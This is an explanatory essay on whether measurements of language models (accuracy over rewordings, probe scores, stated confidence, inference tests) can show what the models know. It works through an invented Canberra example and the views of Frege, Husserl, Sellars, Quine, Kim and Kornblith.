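# Can psychological measurements of AI models show what the models know?

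## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and what makes a belief reasonable. Psychology studies which beliefs people have and how they form them. Research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, involves both subjects. Researchers measure a model's answers, how consistently it gives them, its internal activity as it does so, and the certainty it reports. Many of them write that the model "knows" something. A statement of the form "the model knows that p" is a knowledge attribution. Here p stands for a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. Whether psychological measurements can support such attributions depends on both the experiments and what knowledge is.

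Researchers disagree about whether language models know anything. In a survey for *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues put the question to 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes; among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Models have changed a great deal since then, and opinions may have changed too. But the two groups also preferred different definitions of knowledge, and better models alone would not remove that difference.

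### One answer and four measurements

A user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra". Most people would readily say that it knows the capital. Suppose a researcher takes four measurements to check. All the results below are invented to serve as a running example.

| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over 20 rewordings of the question | 19 answers of "Canberra", 1 of "Sydney" |
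| Score from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's internal activity | 0.93 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" |
| Confidence that the model states when the researcher asks how sure it is | 99% |
| Answers to 10 questions that follow from the fact | 7 right, 3 wrong |

One of the three wrong answers is "yes" to the question of whether a tourist in the middle of Sydney is in the national capital. That answer is hard to reconcile with a stated confidence of 99%, but the conflict doesn't necessarily mean that the researcher made a mistake. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a paper on agents whose beliefs go against their own judgement of what they should believe, argues that a language model can contain, and sometimes use, information about its own errors that is unavailable to its self-assessment. The four methods measure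 different things, so their results can conflict.

### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a system that learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the standard design. The network consists of layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a numerical weight. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which each layer revises based on the surrounding tokens, so "capital" gets different numbers in a question about Australia than in a sentence about bank loans. The network then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The choice often involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

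Activations are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. They are computed anew for each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Whatever the model has retained about Australia is in the weights. A researcher can look in the activations for signs of the model using that information as it processes the question.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Text that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital makes the network a little more likely to predict "Canberra" in similar contexts, while text that mistakenly names Sydney makes it less likely to. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, posttraining, developers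 turn the base model into an assistant by training it first on examples of prompts with good responses and then on people's rankings of responses, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

This description doesn't settle whether the model knows anything. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and so knows nothing, because that is what it learned to do. The inference leaves out posttraining and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. They are equally wary of inferring real competence from good answers, because models can be right for the wrong reasons. Both points are reasons to return to measurements on the trained model.

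### From an output to knowledge

In this report, "knowledge" means knowing that something is so, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished in 1949 from knowing how to do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most academic philosophers since Ryle have held that the two are largely independent. They are easy to confuse in language models. A model's ability to translate well or write working code is at most evidence of knowing how, and a high score on a test of skill does not show whether the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

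Several steps separate the word on the screen from that claim, and each needs a premise of its own.

A model's **output** is a string of letters. We can read it as a remark about a city only if we assume that the model's words refer to things. Some philosophers and linguists deny that they do, arguing that a system that learns only from text never connects its words with the world. Others reply that a word can refer to a thing through a chain of use that leads back to it, which is how a person who has only heard of Canberra can still refer to the city. Researchers who test models' factual answers mostly assume that the words refer.

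A claim that the model has a **stable disposition** to answer "Canberra" covers how it would respond to questions nobody has put to it. Similarly, calling salt soluble is a claim about what it would do in water, even while it sits dry in a jar. Inferring the disposition from the model's answers to the 20 rewordings requires assuming that they are a fair sample of the ways the question might come up. They might not be, for example if they are all short, in English and at the start of a conversation. Early work often did not address this assumption. As Fierro and colleagues recount, a 2019 study counted a fact as known if the model filled in one blank correctly, but a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version with Hamburg.

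To have a **belief** is, roughly, to take something to be the case, which doesn't require consciously thinking about it at the time. Reliably producing the right word is not obviously enough for belief. The loudspeaker on a railway platform announces the right destination every day, and nobody credits it with beliefs about trains. Inferring belief from measurements requires a bridge principle, a premise about which measured facts would be enough for belief (or for knowledge) under a given definition. Philosophers don't agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts representationalists, who think a believer must have an internal representation of the proposition that plays the right part in inference and action, with dispositionalists, who think believing is just having the right pattern of dispositions.

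Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, writes such a pattern down for language models. The term there is "belief*", with an asterisk, for belief without any commitment to consciousness. A model has the belief* that p if it:

- consistently affirms p when someone asks about it directly;
- often brings p in where it is relevant;
- rarely denies p or professes ignorance of it;
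- commonly draws the conclusions that p supports;
- keeps all this up unless new evidence against p arrives.

The imaginary model does well on direct questions and less well on questions that require drawing conclusions. Schwitzgebel sets no sharp cut-off and requires only that the attribution be good enough for the purpose at hand. By that standard, models of early 2025 fell short in general but probably passed for common facts such as the capital of France.

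Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, infer a model's beliefs from its internal states. They train a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, and they count a statement as a belief if the probe classes it as true. With three classes, a statement can qualify with a score barely above one third. They also point out that a model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" and still find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile even though the scores are equal. Similarly, the 0.93 for Canberra doesn't show how plausible the model finds Sydney.

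Whether the model has a **true belief** depends on a fact about Australia as well as on the model. Suppose all 20 rewordings had produced the answer "Sydney", with a high probe score, high confidence and ten consistent follow-up answers. That model would seem to hold its belief more firmly than the original model, but it would not know what the capital is. We need an outside source, such as an atlas, to tell which model is right. Researchers also rely on outside facts when they mark answers right or wrong, and when they train a probe on sentences they have labelled true or false, so "accuracy" is never a purely psychological measurement.

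On the traditional account, **knowledge** is justified true belief. Justification is whatever makes a belief right or reasonable to hold for the purpose of getting at the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the usual reason for requiring it, which is that someone who feels sure, on no basis, that a coin will land tails does not know it will, even if it does. Some philosophers think justification depends on the believer's evidence, while reliabilists think it depends on whether the process that formed the belief mostly produces true beliefs. There may also be a lightweight sense of "know" that doesn't require justification. For example, a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want to count the right answers. Much talk of what models know perhaps uses this sense, in which a true belief is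 enough for knowledge.

Justification is not enough for the stronger sense either. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes a man called Smith who has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, and few philosophers would call it knowledge. A model could similarly produce "Canberra" from a false rule that a country's national university is always in its capital. The Australian National University is in Canberra, so the model could pass all 20 rewordings. None of the four measurements traces where an answer came from.

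Some philosophers dispute that knowledge requires belief. In 1966, Colin Radford described a quiz contestant who thinks he is guessing but keeps getting history dates right because of lessons he has long forgotten. Radford argued that the contestant knows the dates without believing them. If Radford is right, a model that stated low confidence in "Canberra" might still know that it is Australia's capital.

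### Three meanings of "ground"

Saying that measurements can "ground" a knowledge attribution may mean that they are **evidence** for it. The 19 right answers would then be a reason to think the model knows, as a fever is a reason to think someone has an infection. A good reason can still support a false conclusion, and further evidence can outweigh it.

"Ground" can also mean what knowledge **consists in**, which some philosophers want an analysis of knowledge to identify. Schwitzgebel gives this kind of account of belief. On his view, being an extravert is just being disposed to act and react as extraverts do, and believing something is likewise just having the right pattern of dispositions. If he is right, there is no further question about whether a model with the full pattern really believes. A finite test only samples that pattern, so even on this view the 19 answers are not themselves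 the belief.

Or the measurements might **replace** the attribution. The researcher would drop the word "knows" and report 19 out of 20, 0.93, 99% and 7 out of 10. Engineers may find that sufficient, but the report would lack a verdict on whether the model's beliefs are justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology*, to call a belief justified is to say that it is good, correct or permissible to hold it from an epistemic point of view. A score of 7 out of 10 doesn't establish that until someone sets a standard. People also use the word "know" to decide whom to trust, and someone who wants to rely on the model's answers would still have to decide whether to trust it.

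An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others. For example, even if knowledge is not the same thing as passing 20 rewordings, passing them could still be good evidence of knowledge.

### The positions and the points of dispute

Anti-psychologism, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl, holds that facts about how minds work cannot establish what is valid, justified or known. Naturalism is the family of views on which empirical science bears directly on these questions. The most radical version, which readers often attribute to W. V. Quine, holds that psychology should take over the theory of knowledge. Moderate naturalists want psychology to help with some of the questions but leave the standards to philosophy. Some philosophers think that talk of AI models' beliefs is a category mistake or at best a useful fiction, while others think that models plainly have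 beliefs, since they answer questions.

The experiments bear on narrower disputes about whether a model's answers are stable enough to count as beliefs, whether probes find something the model relies on or only something it contains, and whether a belief planted by researchers behaves like one learned in training. Other disputes concern how far to trust a model's statements of confidence, whether a model has any access to its own states that an outside observer lacks, and whether any test can distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess.

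## The view that psychology cannot settle questions of knowledge

Anti-psychologism began as a reply to philosophers who thought psychology could settle questions of logic and knowledge. In the late nineteenth century, experimental psychologists worked in German philosophy departments, and several philosophers concluded that logic was a branch of psychology. Kusch's *Psychologism, History of* lists their usual arguments. One was that psychology studies all the laws of thought, including those that logic studies, so logic is part of psychology. Another was that a discipline concerned with how people should think must rest on a science of how they do think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), much of this drew on John Stuart Mill. In 1843 Mill called the principle of non-contradiction, on which a proposition and its denial cannot both be true, a generalisation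 from experience. He thought its original foundation is that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other.

Critics called this "psychologism", and by Kusch's count more than 130 philosophers were accused of it. Researchers make a similar inference when they conclude directly from 19 right answers and a high probe score that a language model knows something. They infer what the system is entitled to think from how it works.

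### Being true and being taken to be true

Gottlob Frege was a mathematician and one of the founders of modern logic. In *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, a selection that includes unpublished drafts, he thinks it makes no more sense to call the movement of molecules in a brain true than to call an eddy in a river true. Both are processes, and processes do not contradict one another. Only a "thought", Frege's word for a proposition, can be true or false.

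Constant (2003), in *Frege's Anti-Psychologism and the Problem of the Objectivity of Knowledge*, quotes a passage from 1893 with a homely example. If it is true that Frege is writing in his room on 13 July 1893 while the wind howls outside, it remains true even if everyone later takes it to be false. The argument runs:

1. Psychological laws describe when people take a proposition to be true.
2. A proposition can be true even if everyone takes it to be false.
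3. So psychological laws do not determine what is true, and the laws of logic, which are laws of truth, are not psychological laws.

In the Canberra case, the 19 answers, the probe score of 0.93 and the stated confidence of 99% all concern what the model takes to be true, if it takes anything to be true. Whether Canberra is the capital does not depend on what any model answers.

Frege's eddy comparison also applies to probes, which are commonly described as detecting truth. Activations are no more true or false than an eddy is. Constant imagines a "truth-detector" that a defender of psychologism might need, a machine that could examine a brain and find that a sincerely held thought is false. By contrast, a probe that reads what a model takes to be true would miss the error of a model that firmly believed Sydney was the capital of Australia.

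### Exact laws and vague ones

Edmund Husserl's *Prolegomena*, published in 1900, was the most widely discussed attack on psychologism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs three of its arguments, each of which names a feature that logical laws would have if they were psychological and then denies that they have it:

- Psychological laws are vague. Some logical laws are exact. So not all logical laws rest on psychological ones.
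- Psychological laws rest on experience and are only probable. We know logical laws a priori, which means independently of experience, and they are valid without qualification. So they are not psychological laws.
- Psychological laws refer to mental things such as beliefs. Logical laws do not. So they are not psychological laws.

If Canberra is the only national capital and Sydney is a different city, then a tourist in the middle of Sydney is not in the national capital. That inference has no exceptions, and nobody needs to survey reasoners to check it. By contrast, the model's score of 7 out of 10 on the follow-up questions about Canberra is an estimate that could change with the next ten questions, and even a perfect score would not make the inference more valid.

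Husserl also argued that if the laws of inference were laws governing how minds work, nobody would ever commit a fallacy. The model's weights produce the wrong answer about the tourist just as they produce the seven right answers, so calling it wrong requires a standard other than how the model works. Gerardus Heymans, whom Husserl criticized, replied that people who draw a wrong conclusion have misunderstood the terms and are not breaking any law of inference. Perhaps the model is confused about what "national capital" means. If so, the three wrong answers are still wrong, but they measure its grasp of the words more than its logic.

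A further argument of Husserl's concerns relativism, the view that what is true depends on who is judging:

1. If logical laws were laws of human psychology, they would hold only for beings with minds like ours.
2. The same proposition could then be true for one species and false for another.
3. But the meaning of "true" rules that out.
4. So logical laws are not laws of human psychology.

Applied to AI, the argument counts against saying that "Sydney" is "true for the model". If "Sydney" were true for the model, the model would have made no mistake, and an accuracy score would not measure anything.

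These arguments once had such prestige that in 1972 the philosopher Alan Musgrave cited them as evidence that philosophy makes progress. Many now think the arguments beg the question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Moritz Schlick objected in 1910 that logical inferences come from psychological processes, so the existence of exact logical rules might instead show that some psychological laws are exact. Jack Meiland argued in the 1970s that relativists can avoid contradiction by speaking only of "true-for-humans" and "true-for-Martians", never of plain truth. Logicians have also built systems that tolerate some contradictions, which makes it harder to treat the classical laws as the only possible ones.

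Frege's distinction is less vulnerable to these objections. It assumes only that everyone could be wrong about the wind on a July day, and needs no premise about exact or eternal laws. A thorough relativist would reject even that assumption, but a researcher who marks the answer "Sydney" as an error has already accepted it.

### What causes a belief and what supports it

The arguments so far concern truth, but knowledge is also supposed to require justification. On justification, anti-psychologists rely on the difference between the causes of a belief, which produce it, and the reasons for it, which count in favour of its truth. Suppose a juror has heard conclusive evidence of guilt but believes the defendant is guilty only because she dislikes his tattoos. The evidence is a good reason for her belief, but it isn't why she holds it. If she believed he was guilty because of the evidence, it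 would be both reason and cause. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2020) gives the older legal names for the two questions. *Quid facti* is the question of how we in fact came by a piece of knowledge, and *quid juris* is the question of what right we have to it. Frege used the distinction against Mill, granting that people may need experience to learn arithmetic but denying that experience justifies it.

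Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, made the distinction into a division of labour. Actual thinking is vague and fluctuating, and it skips steps. Reichenbach leaves it to psychology. Epistemology replaces it with a "rational reconstruction", a sequence of steps that would justify the result. The difference is roughly that between the way a mathematician finds a theorem and the way the mathematician publishes it. Reichenbach called the two settings the context of discovery and the context of justification. The argument can be put this way:

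1. A conclusion is justified if there are justifiable steps that lead to it.
2. The steps a thinker actually went through are usually not those steps.
3. So a description of actual thinking does not settle whether the conclusion is justified.

Suppose researchers traced every multiplication the model performs between reading the question about Australia's capital and answering "Canberra". They would have a complete account of the discovery, that is, of how the model reached its answer. The justification might be that standard reference works agree on Canberra and are reliable about capitals. These facts support the answer well, however the model produced it.

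The reconstruction equally supports the answer of a model that relies on the false rule about national universities, and that model is in the position of the bad juror. A reconstruction shows that there are good reasons to think that Canberra is the capital, but not whether a particular model's belief rests on them. Whether the model can be said to know the answer depends on that. Reichenbach kept some connection to actual thinking by requiring the reconstruction to satisfy a "postulate of correspondence" with it. *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* notes that Reichenbach's distinction was meant to explain what he called the "descriptive" task of epistemology. Whether a reconstruction corresponds to what a given thinker does is at least partly a psychological question.

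The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew a sharper line in lectures he gave in 1956. Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, considers a person who tends to say "This is green" when looking at something green in normal conditions. On what he calls the "thermometer view", that tendency is all it takes for the report to express knowledge. Sellars thinks the view faces two hurdles. The report must have authority, and perhaps it does, because a listener can infer from it that something green is there. But the speaker must also recognise that authority, which means knowing that such reports are reliable signs of green things. A thermometer knows nothing about its own reliability. Sellars concludes that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and is not to give an empirical description of it. In outline:

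1. To call a state knowledge is to credit the subject with a justification for what it says.
2. An empirical description states what the subject does or would do, which is not yet to credit it with a justification.
3. So no empirical description, however full, amounts to calling the state knowledge.

The words "or would do" matter because, near the start of the lectures, Sellars rejects any analysis of knowledge in other terms, even one with a "lavish sprinkling of subjunctives and hypotheticals". McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, connects that claim with the later remark about the space of reasons. Subjunctives describe dispositions, so on this view even a better sample than 20 rewordings would not show that a model knows something.

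The best possible sample would be a complete record of how likely the model is to give each possible reply to each possible prompt. A user could rely on that record as one relies on a thermometer. It would include the model's replies when someone asks why it says "Canberra", and some of them might mention atlases. But those replies would only be more entries in the record, and someone would still have to judge whether the reasons are good and whether the model's answer depends on them. The stated confidence of 99% might look like the model recognizing its own authority, but it could also be like a second reading from a thermometer.

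Many philosophers think that Sellars requires too much for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of "externalist" theories on which a subject can know something without being aware of what makes it knowledge. These theories fit the case of a small child who sees a dog and seems to know that it is there, although she has no views about the reliability of her own reports. Sellars accepts that, on his view, a learner's early reports may be only superficially like the later ones that express knowledge. He was also writing about observation, so applying his argument to a model that learned about Canberra from text, without observing the city, extends it.

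### Knowledge without a knower

Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, goes further and sets the knower aside. Popper distinguishes the world of physical things, the world of mental states and dispositions, and a "third world" of theories, problems and arguments. His example is a set of logarithm tables that a computer has calculated and printed. Libraries shelve the books, and nobody ever looks at most of the figures. Popper holds that each figure still contains objective knowledge. He also asks us to imagine that all machines are destroyed along with everyone's memory of how to use them. If the libraries survive, civilisation may recover after much suffering. If they go too, it will not return for many millennia. His argument is:

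1. Scientific knowledge consists of theories, problems and arguments.
2. These have their content, and stand in logical relations to one another, whether or not anybody believes them.
3. So the study of what people believe, and why, is irrelevant to the theory of scientific knowledge.

For Popper, an atlas that nobody opens contains the knowledge that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and so does a saved file of the model's answers, whether or not the model believes anything. This account is of limited help in deciding what a model knows. Popper counts false theories as objective knowledge along with true ones, so the file's single answer of "Sydney" would qualify as well as its 19 answers of "Canberra". He also grants that "I know" in ordinary speech is about a subject, and that knowledge in this sense consists of a state of mind or a disposition to behave. "The model knows that p" has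 the same form. A follower of Popper could therefore say that whether such claims are true is an unimportant question, but not that psychology is the wrong way to answer it.

*The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) also objects to leaving the knower out of a theory of knowledge. It argues that Popper's account of how knowledge grows depends on people who criticise theories, and that he never reconciled their role with the independence he claimed for the third world.

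### How far the arguments reach

Frege and Husserl were writing mainly about the laws of logic and mathematics. Vargas (2026), in *Logic, Science and Philosophy from the Husserlian Criticism of Psychologism*, reads Husserl's critique as a contribution to epistemology as well. But Husserl's three arguments about the laws of logic fail when we apply them to a statement like "this model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia". The statement is not exact, since nobody has fixed how many of 20 rewordings of the question a model can get wrong and still count as knowing the answer. We cannot find out a priori whether it is true. And on most accounts it refers to something psychological, because knowing includes believing.

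Frege's argument changes in a similar way. Constant quotes Frege's joke that psychologism would make us allow for the phosphorus in the brain when we prove Pythagoras' theorem. The theorem is true regardless of anybody's brain, but whether Frege believed it surely depended on facts about him.

The arguments therefore bear on some of the steps from output to knowledge and leave others alone.

| Step | What the arguments imply |
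|---|---|
| From a string of letters to a claim about a city | Frege: processes are neither true nor false, so something must determine which proposition the string expresses |
| From outputs to a stable disposition | No obstacle; this is a question about sampling |
| From a disposition to a belief | No obstacle to using psychology, though it needs a bridge principle |
| From a belief to a true belief | Frege: blocked without facts from outside the model |
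| From a true belief to a justified one | Reichenbach and Sellars: blocked without a standard of justification |
| From a justified true belief to knowledge | Sellars: blocked if the only premises are empirical descriptions |

Psychological evidence matters even in the last two rows. The model with the false rule about universities and a model that learned the capital from reliable texts may give the same answer, and the same good reasons for saying "Canberra" are available to both, but they arrive at it differently. If researchers found that the first model was using the university rule, most philosophers would stop saying that it knows the capital. So the causes of a belief can count against saying that a model knows something, even if they never show on their own that it does.

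If Sellars's argument works, knowledge does not consist in a pattern of measurable behaviour. The argument also gives us a reason not to replace the word "knows" with a list of scores. But none of the five philosophers gives a reason to deny that measurements can be evidence. If a model has been right about 98 of 100 capitals, its answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia is some reason to think that this is true.

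### The reply that remains

An anti-psychologist can grant all of this and still argue that facts about how models or people form beliefs do not make any standard of justification the right one. The model knows that Canberra is the capital only if its belief meets such a standard. Measurements would then show what the model knows only when combined with a premise about which standard is right, and no measurement of minds provides that premise. This seems to be the best form of the view, and it does not require exact laws, eternal truths or a third world.

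Frege gave a reason to accept the premise about standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that rules drawn from psychological laws can only require people to conform to their current habits of thought, so the rules cannot be used to judge those habits. A survey of what philosophers count as knowledge has the same limitation, because it records what they think the standard is. How many errors a standard should allow may also depend on what is at stake. The one "Sydney" answer in 20 may not matter in a pub quiz, but it would matter a great deal to someone addressing a thousand letters to the Australian government.

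The obvious reply is that some standards rest on facts. Richard Kroner, a German philosopher who criticised Husserl in 1909, discussed the advice that you ought to sit tight if you want to ride a horse well, which is good advice because of how riding works. Justification might be similar. People who want true beliefs should form them in ways that mostly produce true beliefs, and we could find out by experiment which ways those are. Kroner thought that the basic demand on a reasoner, to think what is true, is different in kind. He compared it to the demand that a warrior be courageous, which does not depend on a prior description of warriors.

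Kroner is closer to Sellars than to Frege or Husserl, who both thought that the laws of logic describe something before they prescribe anything. But the anti-psychologist's case does not depend on Kroner being right. Even on the riding model, someone has to choose the aim and decide how many false beliefs to accept in order to gain a given number of true ones, and experiments can only show the consequences of each choice.

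That claim is much weaker than the one in Popper's title, and some naturalists accept it. Alvin Goldman, for example, leaves it to philosophy to set the standard and uses psychology to find out which beliefs meet it. W. V. Quine's proposal that psychology take over the study of knowledge is harder to reconcile with this claim. Jaegwon Kim objected to Quine that a study that leaves out justification is no longer a study of knowledge.

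## The view that knowledge is a natural phenomenon for science to study

W. V. Quine, an American philosopher and logician, thought that the theory of knowledge should become part of natural science. He argues for this in *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969) on the grounds that an older project, which tried to base all knowledge of nature on sense experience, had failed. Naturalists since then have mostly agreed that science should study knowledge, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very few endorse the paper's position.

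### Why Quine turned to psychology

The older project was meant to prove the truths of natural science from truths about sense experience. It was also meant to define the terms of science, so that anyone could translate a sentence about an apple into sentences about colours, shapes and tastes.

Quine thinks nobody has got further than David Hume did in the eighteenth century in proving claims about the world from observation. Even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed, so someone who has eaten a thousand sweet apples cannot deduce that the next one will be sweet.

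Definition looked more promising than proof. Rudolf Carnap came closest in 1928, with a scheme for translating all statements about the physical world into the terms of sense experience, logic and set theory. A complete translation would have been valuable even without proof, because it would have shown that science could in principle do without its other concepts. But Carnap's scheme assigned colours and other sense qualities to positions in space and time, and the assignments had to change as experience grew, so it never yielded a translation. By 1936 Carnap had settled for weaker rules. They give some of the sentences that imply a sentence containing a new term, and some that follow from it, but they don't let us eliminate the term.

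Quine explained the failure by arguing that most sentences have no consequences for experience on their own. Suppose a traveller believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, drives there and finds no parliament. At least one of the traveller's beliefs was false, but it could have been the belief about the capital, the map or the road signs. Only together did these beliefs predict that the traveller would see a parliament building, so "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can't be translated on its own into a list of experiences.

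The argument for psychology then goes as follows:

1. Nobody can prove science from sense experience.
2. Nobody can translate science into the language of sense experience.
3. A reconstruction that does neither only describes a way in which people might have got from experience to science.
4. Psychology can find out how they actually do it.
5. So it is more sensible to "settle for psychology".

Reichenbach had left the study of actual thinking to psychologists and its reconstruction to philosophers. Quine regards such a reconstruction as a made-up history and prefers to study the real one. In his version of epistemology, a human subject receives input, such as patterns of light on the retina, and eventually produces a description of a three-dimensional world. The scientist studies how the subject produces such a rich description from so little input.

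Research on language models has the same form as the study Quine described. The researcher chooses the text that goes in, records the text that comes out and can read the activations in between. Quine was writing about people, but his scheme doesn't require the subject to be conscious. He defines observation in terms of the stimulation of the senses, whether or not the subject is aware of it.

Quine proposes using psychology, itself a science, to study how people arrive at science. He accepts that this would be circular if the aim were to prove that science is trustworthy. But he has given up on that aim and only wants to understand how evidence leads to theory, for which we may use anything we know. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a sailor who has to rebuild a boat while staying afloat in it.

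Critics think he gave up the aim that mattered. Laurence BonJour, for example, objects that a sceptic can ask whether our reasons for any belief are good enough, and that more science will not answer the question. BonJour may be right about the sceptic, but his objection is less of a problem for a researcher who wants to find out what a language model knows and already trusts reference works such as atlases. That researcher must still avoid the smaller circularity of using the model's own answers as the answer key.

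### Kim's objection and Quine's reply

Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, accepts that nobody can deduce science from sense experience. But he thinks Quine stops asking what makes a belief justified because one answer failed, even though there are less demanding answers, such as that the evidence need only make the belief probable. From Quine's psychology we would learn which inputs cause which beliefs, but not whether the inputs justify them. Since our concept of knowledge includes justification, Kim concludes that Quine's subject is not knowledge. He adds that even if the theory of justification were hopeless, that would give its practitioners no particular reason to take up psychology.

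Kim supports the distinction between causes and evidence by comparing species. The causal patterns that Quine wants psychologists to find are bound to vary between species, including possible non-biological ones, which Kim mentions in passing. How strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion does not depend on the species. Two language models might respond differently to the same page of an atlas, but the page supports the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia equally well in both cases.

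His second argument concerns belief. To study how stimulation leads to beliefs, psychologists have to find out what their subjects believe. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, Kim argues that they can do this only by assuming that a subject is broadly rational and continually checking each supposed belief against the others. When our imaginary model says that a tourist in the middle of Sydney is in the national capital, a researcher might conclude that it has contradictory beliefs, that it misunderstood the question or that it has no belief about the capital. To choose between these explanations, the researcher has to ask what it would be reasonable for someone who believed that Canberra was the capital to say.

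Kim raises a dilemma for researchers who try to avoid this problem by studying internal states without calling them beliefs. If they identify the states by how well they match beliefs, they still have to work out what the beliefs are. If they leave beliefs out, it is unclear what their results have to do with knowledge. The same dilemma applies to probes, whose scores bear on belief only given a bridge principle that links the two.

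Quine thought the word "knowledge" was hopelessly imprecise and was willing to give it up for theoretical purposes, so Kim's first argument may not have troubled him much. Kim's second argument is harder for him to dismiss, because he still has to say what picture of the world his subjects have arrived at.

Quine replied in 1986 that he had never meant to abandon norms. He called normative epistemology a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". Engineers say how a bridge ought to be built, given what it is for and how materials behave. Similarly, given that we want true beliefs or successful predictions, statistics can show why we should avoid the gambler's fallacy, and psychology can show why we should avoid wishful thinking.

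Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, distinguishes seven versions of the objection that a science of knowledge cannot supply norms. He concludes that Quine's reply, which treats epistemology as a kind of engineering, defeats only the four least sophisticated. Engineering can evaluate and prescribe, so it is wrong to say that science can do neither. But engineering's advice depends on a goal. Wrenn gives the example of advising people who want to get the most out of dinner to eat with friends, and people who want to get the most out of heroin to take it with friends. Both pieces of advice could be sound, and the research behind them would not show that only one of the goals is worth having. Some philosophers also think that the norms of belief must hold whatever anyone wants, and engineering does not provide norms of that kind.

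The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks truth has no special status as the goal of reasoning, and that good reasoning is whatever gets people what they value. Kornblith (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, defends a less drastic naturalism than Quine's. He replies to Stich that people need ways of forming mostly true beliefs to work out how to get what they value, whatever that is. For example, someone who cares only about happiness still has to find out what will make her happy.

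Kornblith's answer assumes that the believer has goals, and it isn't obvious that a language model has any of its own. Its users have goals that give them reason to want its answers to be true, but people want accurate thermometers for the same reason, and that doesn't make a thermometer a knower. For a model without goals, Kornblith's answer would give us a standard for a good instrument, and we would need a further argument to apply that standard to the model's own beliefs.

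### Kornblith's natural kind

Kornblith thinks questions about knowledge are legitimate and does not want to replace them with other questions. He thinks philosophers should answer them by studying knowledge itself instead of our concept of it. To understand aluminium, we examine samples of the metal instead of people's concept of it, which may well be mistaken. Philosophers should likewise collect clear cases of knowledge, look for what they have in common and be prepared to reclassify some of them.

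This only works if the cases have something in common, and Kornblith thinks they do, because knowledge is a natural kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts kinds such as dogs and hurricanes with arbitrary classes such as things to take from one's home during a fire. We can learn something about other dogs by studying how one dog digests its food, but we can't learn about a cat by studying a passport, even if we would take both from a fire.

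Kornblith takes his examples from cognitive ethology, the study of intelligent behaviour in animals. One is Carolyn Ristau's work on piping plovers, small shore birds that nest on the ground. When an intruder comes near the nest, a plover may drag a wing as if it were broken and move off, drawing the intruder away. It looks back, and if the intruder isn't following, it may return and try again. Ethologists explain such flexible behaviour by saying that the bird wants to protect its nest and has beliefs about where the intruder is.

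Why add that the bird knows? A plover that merely believes a fox is near will act just like one that knows it. Kornblith's answer is that we need knowledge to explain the abilities of a species. Plovers can form beliefs about intruders because their ancestors' beliefs, formed in the same way, were mostly true, and birds that acted on them raised more young. He concludes that knowledge consists of true beliefs that:

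- a reliable process has produced;
- help to produce behaviour that meets the animal's biological needs;
- thereby figure in the explanation of why natural selection preserved the traits behind them.

If this is right, scientists can detect knowledge much as they detect other biological traits. They would show that an animal has beliefs, that the process behind them is reliable in the animal's surroundings, and that the animal's success depends on it. They would not need the plover to justify its beliefs, which Sellars's view seems to require.

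Goldman, himself a naturalist, asks how Kornblith knows that knowledge is more than true belief. He doubts that ethologists discovered this, and thinks it comes from our understanding of the word "knowledge", which is what philosophers study when they analyse concepts. Kornblith could reply that we start with a rough idea of which cases are clear and that research corrects it, as it did with metals. But the rough idea has to come from somewhere, and it affects which cases researchers collect.

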